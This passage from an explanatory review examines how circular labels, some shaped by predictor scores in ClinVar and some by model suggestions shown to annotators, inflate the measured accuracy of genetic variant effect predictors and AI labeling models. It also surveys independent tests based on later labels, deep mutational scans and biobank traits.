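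These filters remove repeated variants, but not labels that already depend on a predictor. The 2020 variants could not reveal that problem either, because laboratories had classified them under the same rules. Excluding VUS was reasonable because they have no usable label, but it also removed the variants that had stayed unclassified because of a low or conflicting predictor score. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* that the calibration was based on the assumption that predictors played no major role in the labels.

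If the assumption is wrong, missing benign variants may matter more than missing pathogenic ones. Suppose a tool gives high scores to 80% of pathogenic variants and to 50 of 1,000 benign ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16, which is moderate evidence. If half of those 50 benign variants remain VUS because PP3 conflicts with the evidence that they are harmless, the benchmark contains 975 benign variants, 25 of them with high scores. The ratio rises to 31, close to the cut-off for strong evidence. Nobody knows how many such variants are missing from ClinVar. Predictors could add only one point when laboratories made most of these labels, which limits the effect, but a few missing variants can still change the ratio substantially because its denominator is so small.

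Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, calibrated the newer tools AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY on the same ClinVar sets, and listed "potential circularities" among the limitations. The age of those sets is an advantage, because no laboratory could have used AlphaMissense, released in 2023, to make a label in 2019 or 2020. However, the older tools that laboratories did use may share some of its mistakes.

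### How many labels change

In *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that giving predictors up to four points turned far fewer VUS into likely pathogenic variants than might be expected. They took seven sets of variants that a Toronto children's hospital had classified, six from gene panel tests and one from genome-wide sequencing. For each of eight predictors, they replaced the original PP3 or BP4 evidence with the predictor's newly calibrated strengths and kept all other evidence.

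A median of 5% of VUS changed class, ranging from about 3% in the genome-wide set to 10% in the panel for Noonan syndrome, a developmental disorder. No VUS became pathogenic, and six became benign. VARITY scores changed the class of the most VUS, about 7%, and PolyPhen-2 scores the fewest, about 1%. The effect of the new rules could be somewhat larger, because Dubé and colleagues reclassified only variants for which the hospital had already used predictor evidence. Still, most VUS lack so much other evidence that even a strong score cannot change their class.

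But reclassifying 5% of VUS can add many new labels, because VUS greatly outnumber the variants that laboratories can classify. *Identification of novel variants in carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 gene* applied the new recommendations to 328 missense variants of that gene in ClinVar. The number of VUS fell from 312 to 294, a drop of about 6%, while the number of likely pathogenic variants rose from 15 to 31 and the number of pathogenic variants rose from zero to two. A benchmark that used the new classifications would have had more than twice as many positives, and over half of them would have been labeled positive because of the new predictor evidence.

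Testing one predictor on labels made with another may not reduce circularity much. When two of the tools in the Toronto data both moved a variant, they nearly always moved it in the same direction. Both may have been right, but if labels are made with REVEL, AlphaMissense could also be scored as correct where the two tools make the same mistake.

Stenton and colleagues addressed a different worry, that too many variants would now qualify as strong. In 300 people with a suspected rare disease, they found a median of 75.5 rare missense variants per person in disease genes, of which only one reached strong evidence. They also emphasized that a variant with strong predictor evidence alone remains a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). For further reassurance, they noted that ClinVar listed no more than 10% of the strong-scoring variants as benign or likely benign. That figure is weaker evidence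 than it looks because, depending on the tool, 63% to 79% of these variants were VUS or had conflicting classifications, and at least a fifth of those with a definite label were benign or likely benign. A high score also makes it harder for a laboratory to call a variant benign.

The next edition of the ACMG/AMP rules could make some labels depend on predictions alone. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues piloted the draft by giving 30 test variants to experienced laboratories (*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*). They described the evidence for one missense variant as "Predict data only" and expected a classification of likely benign, based on a single negative point. All 26 classifications were likely benign, but 42.3% of the curators said they disagreed with the result. They expected another missense variant with the same description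 to reach likely pathogenic with eight points, but their poster does not show what those points consisted of.

If the final rules keep that part of the draft, some of a benchmark's negative examples could be there only because a predictor scored them as harmless. Biesecker and colleagues were still changing the rules in response to the pilot, and ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists revisions to the points calculator as late as July. ClinGen warns that the calculator is not for clinical use.

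### Double counting is a separate problem

Geneticists also worry about double counting, which is easy to confuse with circular testing. It occurs when a laboratory counts the same fact twice while classifying a variant. For example, a variant may lie in a region of a protein that evolution has preserved almost unchanged because the protein cannot work without it. The laboratory gives the variant two points under PM1 for lying in an important region, then two more under PP3 for a high predictor score. But the score may be high largely because the region is so well preserved.

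If the two pieces of evidence are independent, four points raise the chance that the variant is pathogenic from 10% to 68%. If they are the same fact, the correct total is two points and the chance is 32%. A laboratory that counted that fact twice would be far too confident, which could harm the patient even if nobody used the label to test a predictor.

Pejaver and colleagues proposed that laboratories limit PM1 and PP3 to four points combined, and use tools that do not directly take a variant's population frequency as input, because other codes already count it. Under the four-point limit, the variant in the opening example, with a REVEL score high enough for strong evidence, would get seven points instead of nine.

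Neither precaution makes a benchmark independent of the predictors it tests. A laboratory could count every fact once and still use REVEL's score to decide a label, and that label would be unsuitable for testing REVEL. A laboratory that counts the same family's medical history twice may assign a wrong label, but the label isn't circular if the laboratory never looked at a predictor.

A laboratory may classify a variant using a predictor that was trained on that same variant. Suppose ClinVar lists a variant as pathogenic, a developer trains a predictor on it, and the predictor then gives it a high score. A laboratory that reviews the variant again may count the score as evidence of pathogenicity (PP3), although the score partly repeats the earlier classification. Karchin, Radivojac and colleagues (2024) warn in *Improving transparency of computational tools for variant effect prediction* that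 the score then provides little additional evidence, and they ask developers to tell users whether a variant was in the training data.

Users may also struggle to find out what data a predictor uses. Pejaver and colleagues recommended REVEL as a tool that makes no direct use of population frequency, but Nelson and colleagues list population frequency among the data it combines. If specialists describe a leading tool differently, staff in a busy laboratory are unlikely to spot every overlap.

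### Why the influence is hard to trace

The simplest remedy would be to remove every label that depended on a predictor. Wilcox and colleagues could do this because ClinGen's panels record their codes, but most of ClinVar comes from individual laboratories. Karchin and colleagues point out that ClinVar may not list all the criteria behind a classification, and that researchers whose publications supply the Human Gene Mutation Database may use predictors without mentioning them. The absence of PP3 from a record therefore does not show that no predictor was used.

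Nelson and colleagues faced this problem with cancer genes. They could identify variants that qualified for their labels without predictor evidence in the ClinGen data and in two genes, *TP53* and *TERT*. For *BRCA1*, *BRCA2* and *ATM*, the public records did not contain enough information, so they used the labels as they were and warned that this might overstate the tools' accuracy.

Even a record that includes PP3 may not name the tool, and an evaluator needs to know whether the score came from REVEL, an older version of REVEL or something else. Pejaver and colleagues asked for ClinVar entries to include the tool's exact version and raw score, and Stenton and colleagues asked laboratories to report the tool and version they used. Evaluators could use this information to remove the points a predictor had contributed, but it would not show whether seeing a high score had led a curator to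 judge the other evidence more generously.

A predictor's influence can also pass from one laboratory to another. The 2015 rules included a code, PP5, for variants that a reputable source had already reported as pathogenic. If that source had relied on a predictor, a laboratory that used PP5 could be influenced by the predictor without running it. Laner tells students that PP5 is no longer valid and that they should look for the evidence behind any classification they find in a database. That evidence may no longer be available for older entries.

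## Which independent tests did geneticists build, and what did they show?

Evaluators can rarely tell which existing labels depended on a predictor, so geneticists have tested predictors in other ways. Some waited for new labels that were created after the predictors were built. Others replaced expert labels with laboratory measurements or volunteers' health records, and one group kept the expert labels but removed the evidence that came from predictors.

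### Labels made after the predictions

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) is a series of challenges in which teams predict the effects of genetic variants before the answers are known. In a challenge that closed in October 2021, teams scored missense variants across the whole genome. The assessors then waited for others to classify some of those variants. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* gives the results for 60 predictors. Twelve came from the teams, and most of the rest were established tools.

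The test set contained 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants that had entered ClinVar or the Human Gene Mutation Database by April 2023. The assessors removed every variant that already had a pathogenic or benign label when the challenge closed, since the tools might have trained on it. They also removed newly labeled variants that changed the same amino acid as an already labeled one, because a tool could have learned that changes at that position were harmful.

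MetaRNN and ClinPred had the highest AUROC, 0.92. AlphaMissense, which learned from protein sequences and structures rather than clinical labels, reached 0.88, as did VARITY_R.

A much cruder predictor also did fairly well. The assessors gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's earlier labels that were pathogenic. This baseline reached 0.74, about as good as the best score based only on evolutionary conservation. It works much like the protein vote that beat FatHMM-W in 2015, and here it succeeded on variants that nobody had labeled before. Testing on newly labeled variants therefore does not address type 2 circularity, where a tool learns which genes have mostly pathogenic labels.

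To deal with that, the assessors made a smaller set of 2,140 variants from 504 genes, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene. The baseline would score exactly 0.5 on such a set, because each of its scores occurs equally often among pathogenic and benign variants. Many tools trained on clinical labels, especially meta-predictors, did worse on this set than on the full one, while AlphaMissense and other tools that had never used such labels did not. The assessors could not tell how much of the drop reflects bias and how much real differences between genes.

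MetaRNN and ClinPred had a further advantage because both use a variant's frequency in the population. Laboratories often call a variant benign because it is too common to cause a rare disease, so the tool and the label may rest on the same fact. The assessors had removed variants with a frequency above 5%, but the remaining benign variants were still more common than the pathogenic ones. When they kept only the very rare benign variants, both tools did markedly worse, though still better than most others. BayesDel comes in two versions, which allows a cleaner comparison. The version that uses frequency did about 4% better on the full set, but the version without it did better on the rarest benign variants, which laboratories most need help with.

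As the assessors acknowledge, some of these labels may still rest on predictors, though not on AlphaMissense, which came out later. It is hard to judge labels by their apparent quality. Nearly every predictor scored higher on a subset of 47 variants, each classified the same way by several laboratories, than on the full set. The assessors mention both better labels and greater circularity as possible explanations. The laboratories may have agreed partly because they had looked up the same predictors, but 47 variants are too few to decide between the two explanations.

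### Measurements in cells

A deep mutational scan measures the effects of mutations without relying on clinicians' opinions or predictors' scores. Researchers make thousands of versions of one gene, each with a different change, and put them into cells. In one common design, the cells are yeast that lack an essential gene and can grow only if the human version does the same job. Researchers then use sequencing to find which versions became rarer as the yeast grew, and those are the damaging ones. Another design attaches a fluorescent tag to the protein, so cells are dimmer if their version breaks down too quickly.

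Livesey and Marsh (2023), in *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning*, compared 55 predictors with scans of 26 human proteins. For each protein, they measured how closely a predictor's ranking of the variants matched the scan's ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A predictor gains nothing from identifying a protein as important, because only its ordering of variants within that protein counts. Some predictors do not score every variant, so Livesey and Marsh compared them in pairs, using only the variants both had scored, and ranked each predictor by how often it matched the scans more closely than the other did.

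ESM-1v, a language model trained on 98 million protein sequences without disease labels, ranked first. VARITY ranked highest among the tools trained on labeled variants. It had also trained on ten of the scans in the test, but it still came fourth when Livesey and Marsh left those scans out.

They then checked whether the tools ranked similarly on the scans and on clinical data. For 985 proteins, they tested how well each tool separated pathogenic ClinVar variants from variants found in the general population. Among tools not trained on labels, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.946. Tools trained on labels fit this pattern less well. MetaRNN, ClinPred, BayesDel and two others did much better on the clinical data than their scan results would suggest.

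Two years later, Livesey and Marsh (2025) published a larger comparison, *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*. They tested 97 predictors on scans of 36 proteins, after removing all variants that appeared in ClinVar or in the population database gnomAD. They grouped the predictors by their training data and again compared performance on the scans with performance on clinical data, this time for 819 proteins.

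| What the predictors had learned from | Correlation between results on scans and on clinical data |
|---|---|
| No human variants | 0.978 |
| Human population data, but no clinical labels | 0.994 |
| Clinical labels, directly or through another tool | 0.839 |

The middle figure comes from only six tools, so the gap between it and the first figure means little. The contrast with the last row is more informative. SNPred and MetaRNN ranked first and second on the clinical data but 13th and 18th on the scans. CPT-1 ranked first on the scans and also ranked first on the clinical data among tools that had used no human variants.

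Livesey and Marsh attribute most of this difference to circularity, which is plausible because they did not try to remove training variants from the clinical data. But tools trained on patient data might also pick up something about disease that the scans do not measure, in which case their higher clinical rank would be justified. Livesey and Marsh doubt this, partly because VARITY, whose developers took unusual care to limit bias in training, did no better on the clinical data than its scan results predicted. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from one family of tools. The comparison also cannot separate training overlap from label circularity, since both would raise a tool's clinical rank.

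### An assay is not a disease

Some developers object to using scans as a test. *MutationAssessor in cBioPortal*, which presents a new version of a predictor for cancer mutations, argues that the assays are narrow and of "uncertain relevance" to what happens in the body.

The scans can misjudge whether a variant causes disease. The fluorescent-tag method measures how much protein a cell contains, so a protein that is stable but doesn't work looks normal. In their 2023 study, Livesey and Marsh also used the scans themselves to separate pathogenic variants from population variants. The scans beat every predictor for four proteins, including the cancer proteins p53 and BRCA1, but did rather badly for several others. For TPK1, an enzyme that processes vitamin B1, pathogenic variants tended to look healthier than population variants.

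Scans and predictors can also make the same error without either having influenced the other. Some pathogenic variants of calmodulin, a protein that responds to calcium, produce a faulty protein that interferes with the normal copies, which can do more harm than having no protein from the affected gene. A yeast growth assay would probably rate such a variant as milder than one that destroys the protein. Most predictors are also poor at recognizing this kind of damage, so they would agree with the assay and both would be wrong.

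The usual answer to the objection is to use many scans. The best tool varied greatly from protein to protein, so a comparison based on one or two assays would be weak evidence, but the peculiarities of individual assays should matter less across 36 proteins. The close match between scan and clinical rankings supports this, most strongly for the tools that had not seen human variants, because neither training overlap nor memorized labels can explain their clinical results. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* likewise reports that predictors and assays mostly agree on clinically relevant variants, and that large disagreements expose weaknesses in both.

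However, the predictors had some influence on which measurements were in the test. Many proteins had several sets of scores, for example from different laboratories or growth conditions, and in both studies Livesey and Marsh kept the set with the highest median correlation with the predictors. Using the median prevents any single predictor from determining which set is kept. It still favors measurements that agree with most predictors, and could put a predictor at a disadvantage if it is right where the majority is wrong.

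The choice of measurement affects the results. In the 2023 study, different sets of scores for the same protein typically correlated at only 0.54. In the 2025 study, the best predictor for each protein had an average correlation of 0.58 with the chosen scan. A good predictor therefore matches a scan about as well as another experiment on the same protein would, and it would be hard to show from these data that one tool is much better than a close competitor.

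Scans are also losing some of their independence, because developers have started to train on them. Five of the 97 tools in the 2025 comparison had done so, and Livesey and Marsh left out the relevant proteins when testing those tools. Correcting for this is harder when developers use scans without training on them. ESM-1v was not trained on any scans, but its developers chose it from several candidate models by how well each matched scan results.

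### The health of volunteers

Biobanks, which are large collections of DNA and health data, are a third source of answers. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* (Tabet, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used the UK Biobank, which had sequenced the genes of about 470,000 volunteers. The study tested how well 24 predictors could infer people's traits from their rare missense variants, using 140 gene-trait pairs that earlier studies had linked.

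One of the genes was *LDLR*, which makes the receptor for LDL cholesterol. If a predictor works, people whose *LDLR* variants get high scores should have more LDL cholesterol in their blood and be more likely to take a cholesterol-lowering drug. The blood test for cholesterol doesn't depend on any predictor, and none of the predictors had been trained on the volunteers' traits.

AlphaMissense was the best tool, or statistically tied with the best, for 132 of the 140 pairs, more than any other tool. Tabet and colleagues repeatedly resampled the volunteers and called two tools tied if the difference between them could easily have been chance, so ties are common for pairs with few carriers. Across all pairs, AlphaMissense was significantly better than every other tool except VARITY.

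They repeated the test on 116 of the pairs in *All of Us*, an American cohort of about 245,000 people. More than half of them belong to racial or ethnic minorities, whereas more than 90% of UK Biobank volunteers have European ancestry. AlphaMissense and REVEL were each best or tied for best in 110 pairs. The full rankings were similar in the two cohorts, so the result does not seem to depend on one population.

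Predictors had also helped to select some of the genes in this test. The earlier studies had found the genes by checking whether people with rare variants differed in some trait, and some of those studies had used a predictor to decide which variants to count. A gene was then more likely to be found if that predictor worked well on it. Tabet and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most of the leading tools, including AlphaMissense and VARITY, were not used in those studies. They do not list REVEL among the unused tools, so the selection may have helped it tie for first place.

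The traits also differ greatly from the diseases that laboratories try to diagnose. Body mass index accounted for 23 of the 140 pairs, and a variant that slightly raises someone's weight is very different from one that causes a severe childhood disease. The study didn't test whether any particular score is high enough to count as evidence in a diagnosis. Its main value is in showing that much the same tools do well on the traits as on the scans, even though blood tests and yeast cultures have little in common. For the tools in both comparisons, Livesey and Marsh found a correlation of 0.93 between success on the scans and the number of traits on which a tool was best or tied.

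### Labels without the predictor's evidence

Biobanks and scans avoid label circularity by not using clinical labels, but those are the labels laboratories need to get right. The alternative is to keep clinical labels but use only those that would stand without a predictor. Wilcox and colleagues did this in 2021 by deleting the codes PP3 and BP4 from the records of ClinGen's expert panels. A recent study extended the idea to laboratory assays, which have their own codes and can influence labels in the same way.

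In *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assays and predictors alone could classify variants in 40 disease genes, without family histories, symptoms or population frequencies. They converted each assay result and predictor score into points, added the two, and applied the usual cut-offs for pathogenic and benign.

Using REVEL as the predictor, they compared the results with 10,228 existing ClinVar labels. About 69% of the variants kept their label, and 30% became VUS for lack of other evidence. Only 67 went from pathogenic to benign or the reverse, which is 0.66% of all the variants, or 0.94% excluding those that became VUS.

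Tejura and colleagues removed variants that had been used to train REVEL. For four genes with well-known scans, they used ClinVar labels from 2018, because laboratories might have relied on those scans when assigning later labels. But many of the other labels could still depend on an assay or predictor. ClinVar labels had also helped to determine how many points each score was worth. In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) set a predictor's cut-offs separately for each gene that has enough labeled variants. For the cancer gene *MSH2*, this raised the share of labeled variants for which REVEL gave evidence in the right direction from 53% to 93%. This is useful if the labels are sound, but if a predictor influenced them, the new cut-offs will reflect that influence.

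For a stricter test, Tejura and colleagues used 351 variants from the ClinGen panels that had a definite label and an assay result. They removed all evidence from assays and predictors and reclassified the variants from what remained. Only 194 still had a definite label, so the other 45% had needed the removed evidence. The rate of disagreement with the new labels was 2.23%, more than three times the rate with ClinVar's labels.

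We would expect this pattern if circular labels had made the first figure look too good, but the second figure is based on only about four variants, 2.23% of the 179 left from the original 194 after Tejura and colleagues removed REVEL's training variants. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.6%. For MutPred2, another predictor, the figure was 2.86%, or one variant out of 35.

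The two sets of labels also differ in ways unrelated to circularity. Of the 67 disagreements with ClinVar, 62 were variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic and the new method called benign. Pathogenic labels make up 90% of the stripped set. If half of the ClinVar labels were pathogenic, for example, the new method would have called about 1.2% of those benign. That rate would produce about two disagreements on average among the 179 stripped labels, and four or more about one time in seven.

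However, the stripped set probably contains fewer difficult variants than ClinVar, because a label that survives without assays or predictors must have strong support from other evidence. That should make disagreements rarer. The stripped variants also come from only 11 genes, and a problem with one assay could account for all four disagreements. When Tejura and colleagues used older methods to assign the points, disagreement with ClinVar rose to 0.95%, but disagreement with the stripped labels fell to 1.69%, or three variants. The gap between the two disagreement rates is a reason to collect more stripped labels, but it does not measure how much circularity inflates agreement with ClinVar.

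Geneticists also had another check that used no labels. In *All of Us*, people who carried variants with assay evidence of harm were significantly more likely to have the relevant disease for 14 of the 17 gene–disease pairs with enough data. This shows that the assays detect something real, but not that any single classification is correct.

If laboratories adopt the method, labels that don't depend on assay or predictor evidence could become harder to find. The method gave a definite class to 12,135 of 16,115 variants of uncertain significance in the 40 genes, and nearly all of those 12,135 were classed as benign. These new labels rest entirely on assay or predictor evidence, so none would remain without it. For 922 of the benign ones, the predictor was the only evidence.

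### What the rankings have in common

The tools whose measured performance fell most when evaluators stopped using ordinary clinical labels were meta-predictors trained on such labels. The figures for three leading tools show the difference.

| Predictor | Later clinical labels (AUROC) | Scans (rank among 97) | Biobank traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRNN | 0.92 | 18th | Not tested |
| VARITY | 0.88 | 9th | Not significantly behind the winner |
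| AlphaMissense | 0.88 | 2nd | 1st in the UK Biobank, level with REVEL in *All of Us* |

A laboratory that looked only at the first column would choose MetaRNN. Based on the scans, it might choose AlphaMissense or CPT-1 instead, but the other two comparisons did not include them. MetaRNN still performed well, beating most of the 97 predictors on the scans and most of its rivals on very rare benign variants. Circular tests seem to have exaggerated the lead of some good tools over others far more often than they made a poor tool look good, as they did with FatHMM-W.

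Tools that do not use clinical labels have also caught up with those that do. In 2023 they filled most of the top ten places on the scans, whereas most of them had trailed the tools that used labels in an earlier comparison by Livesey and Marsh. They are easier to test because they cannot have memorized clinical labels, though laboratories can still use their scores to make new ones.

In *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish every variant they trained on, not just the name of the database, because a database's contents change. Developers of meta-predictors should also be able to account for each component's training data, and nobody should train on private data that they cannot disclose. For tests against clinical labels, Livesey and colleagues advise evaluators to exclude training variants and other variants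 at the same positions. It is safest to exclude every gene used in training and its close relatives, but evaluators can also score each gene separately or balance the labels within genes.

*Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes a comparison of 47 existing tools. The comparison ignored each tool's scores for variants used to train that tool or its components, so it had to leave out 14 other tools whose training data were unavailable.

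Researchers disagree about whether developers should also publish their scores. The developers of PrimateAI-3D, a predictor that learned partly from variation in other primates, argued for restricting access to scores because other developers could build them into meta-predictors, making fair comparisons harder. Livesey and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider secrecy worse, since nobody can independently test a tool whose scores are unavailable. They also advise against describing scores in clinical terms. For example, AlphaMissense labels variants "likely pathogenic", a phrase that laboratories reserve for conclusions based on all the evidence, so a reader could easily mistake a prediction for a diagnosis.

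The guidelines mention that predictors may influence ClinVar's labels, but developers cannot prevent this even by following every recommendation, because it depends on the laboratories and databases that record the labels. The CAGI assessors therefore call on clinical databases to document the evidence behind each classification. This would let evaluators produce thousands of labels with the predictor evidence removed, instead of relying on fewer than 200.

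## Do people who see a model's suggestion still give independent labels?

A laboratory that uses a variant effect predictor may record this with the code PP3, but other fields often keep no record of a model's use. In AI-assisted labeling, a model proposes a label for each item and a person accepts or edits it. The finished dataset may not show how carefully the person checked each label. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of scan collections used to train medical AI, reports that 35% of the collections have labels that AI drafted and experts refined, while experts labeled 60% by hand.

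People who review a model's suggestions are unlikely to catch every mistake, partly because of two tendencies psychologists have described. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has already seen, whoever supplied it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. Either can lead a reviewer to approve a mistake they would not have made alone. The label then contains the model's mistake, which tends to inflate the model's score.

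### Correcting a parser's work

Linguists used AI-assisted labeling long before chatbots. To build and test programs that analyze grammar, they need sentences in which someone has marked each word's part of speech and the word it depends on. (In "she reads old books", "old" depends on "books" and "books" on "reads".) In the early 1990s, the builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of such sentences, compared correcting a program's part-of-speech labels with labeling from scratch. They found that correcting was faster and produced more consistent, higher-quality labels. Projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages then adopted the method.

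Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how seeing a model's suggestion affects evaluation. They took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and had five trained students make three answer keys. For one key, a student annotated each sentence from scratch and another student reviewed the result. For the other two, students reviewed the output of the parsers Turbo and RBG, programs that identify which word depends on which. Nobody told the reviewers whether a person or a program had produced the annotations. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three keys, counting a word as correct if the parser linked it to the right word and named the right relation.

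| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's annotation, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored the same on the human key, but each scored about four points higher than the other on the key drafted from its own output. Each also scored two to three points higher on the key drafted from the other parser's output than on the human key. Drafting the key with a different parser therefore removed only part of the effect, because the two parsers often gave the same answer where the human annotators gave a different one.

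The parsers might have deserved the higher scores if their answers were better than the students'. To check, Berzak and colleagues had students rank the conflicting answers for sentences they had not worked on, without knowing where the answers came from. These judges preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of disagreements. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases where a reviewer had approved an answer given by only one parser, but split almost evenly where both parsers had given the same answer. A parser's lead on its own key was therefore mostly undeserved, but some of its gain on the other parser's key may have been fair.

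The human key was also affected by anchoring, since its reviewers started from someone else's work and changed only about 5% of it.

### Suggestions from language models

Many labeling tasks have rules less strict than those of grammar and allow several plausible answers, so a suggestion can more easily influence which one a person chooses. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on such a task with 410 crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. Most of them labeled quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a label entered the answer key if at least three of them chose it.

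One group worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers had not seen them and 81% to 87% when they had, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model answers against each set of labels. They used F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and is high only if most of the model's labels match the workers' and include most of the labels the workers gave. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Another model, Llama 3.1, scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison.

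It is hard to say which set of labels is better, because even workers without help often disagreed, and no expert settled the disputes. The suggestions may have drawn attention to themes workers had overlooked. But the choice of labels would change what a researcher concluded about the community. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the blind labels, with four quotes, but tied for second most common in the assisted labels, with 19.

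GPT-4's suggestions didn't save workers time. They spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers felt more confident when they had the suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recommends testing a model on labels it has influenced, but they expect it to happen more often as developers add human reviewers to automated systems. Such influence can be hard to rule out even when developers are careful. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a system in which a language model assesses whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results, and experts can change any part of the assessment. Its developers could count the changes, but they could not guarantee that seeing the model's answer had no effect on the experts, and they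 left measuring that effect to future work.

### Which mistakes get through

Reviewers catch some kinds of mistakes much more reliably than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors in them, and had the correct answers from experts. Workers caught 82% of typos, such as two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

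Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many would have misapplied the rules without them. The cause matters little for testing the model, because either way an answer key corrected by these workers would still contain most of the model's errors in applying the rules, even though most of its careless slips would be gone.

Several remedies did not work. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row, which might have made people more cautious. Requiring workers to correct each figure they rejected made them reject fewer. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures.

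Wrong suggestions sway experts too, though less than they sway novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was advice from a new AI product. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and gave wrong advice on 12 of the other 40, so the size of the drop may be different with real products.

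### One set of x-rays, two answer keys

To test whether assistance improves labels, researchers need an answer key, and that key may not be independent of the model. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored the same decisions against two keys. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee x-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without, four weeks apart. The x-rays came from a public repository, and the assistant had been trained on that repository's labels. It matched those labels on 70% of the x-rays, a level the researchers chose so that the assistant would make mistakes for the students to catch.

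Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two radiologists in training grade the x-rays without seeing the repository's labels or the assistant's output. This panel graded 23 of the 50 x-rays as indeterminate, between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. That gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in a simpler check.

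In the assisted session, students answered before seeing the assistant's answer, so the researchers could count how often they changed their minds. By the repository's labels, students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, a net gain of 125. The 23 x-rays that the panel could not classify account for 90 of those 125. On these, students seem to have learned from the assistant how doubtful cases are labeled in the repository, which may have little to do with recognizing disease.

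The panel's labels are not clearly better than the repository's. Its three members agreed only slightly when they graded alone, and they tended to give higher grades than the repository, so the two sets of labels may reflect different standards. Measured against the repository's labels, the gain on the 27 clear x-rays was also small, which means the contrast comes more from leaving out doubtful x-rays than from relabeling the rest. However, when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 x-rays and counted the doubtful ones as all healthy or all diseased, the gain was small and statistically insignificant both times. The benefit therefore looked solid against the repository's labels but not against any version of the panel's.

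### Why use assistance at all?

Labels made without seeing a model's output also contain mistakes. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared data a model extracted from cancer patients' notes with data staff had entered during routine work. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the staff's entries did not match the reviewed values. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which concerns what a remark reveals about its speaker, a model identified "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is a vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. The project could compare the two because the annotators had answered before seeing the model's answers.

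Some of the best evidence that model suggestions help labelers comes from hospital records, where the relevant facts may be spread over hundreds of notes. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors and a medical student to fill in a research database for 20 patients each. They searched the records themselves for half the patients and corrected a language model's answers, which came with links to the supporting notes, for the other half. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6 with the model's answers. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, measured against a key that a clinician had separately built using the full records.

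The model's own accuracy averaged 92% on nine items but 69% over all twelve, because it never found an answer for the other three and these counted as zero. The 69% figure may therefore exaggerate how much better people and model did together than the model did alone. Much of the assisted clinicians' improvement may have come from accepting the suggestions of a model that was usually right, although the comparison between them and the model is loose because the two tests did not cover the same set of items.

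The benefits also depend on the labeler's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* found that AI assistance cut the time experts needed to outline air spaces in the skull by more than 80%, but cautions that this is not evidence that they anchored less on the AI's output.

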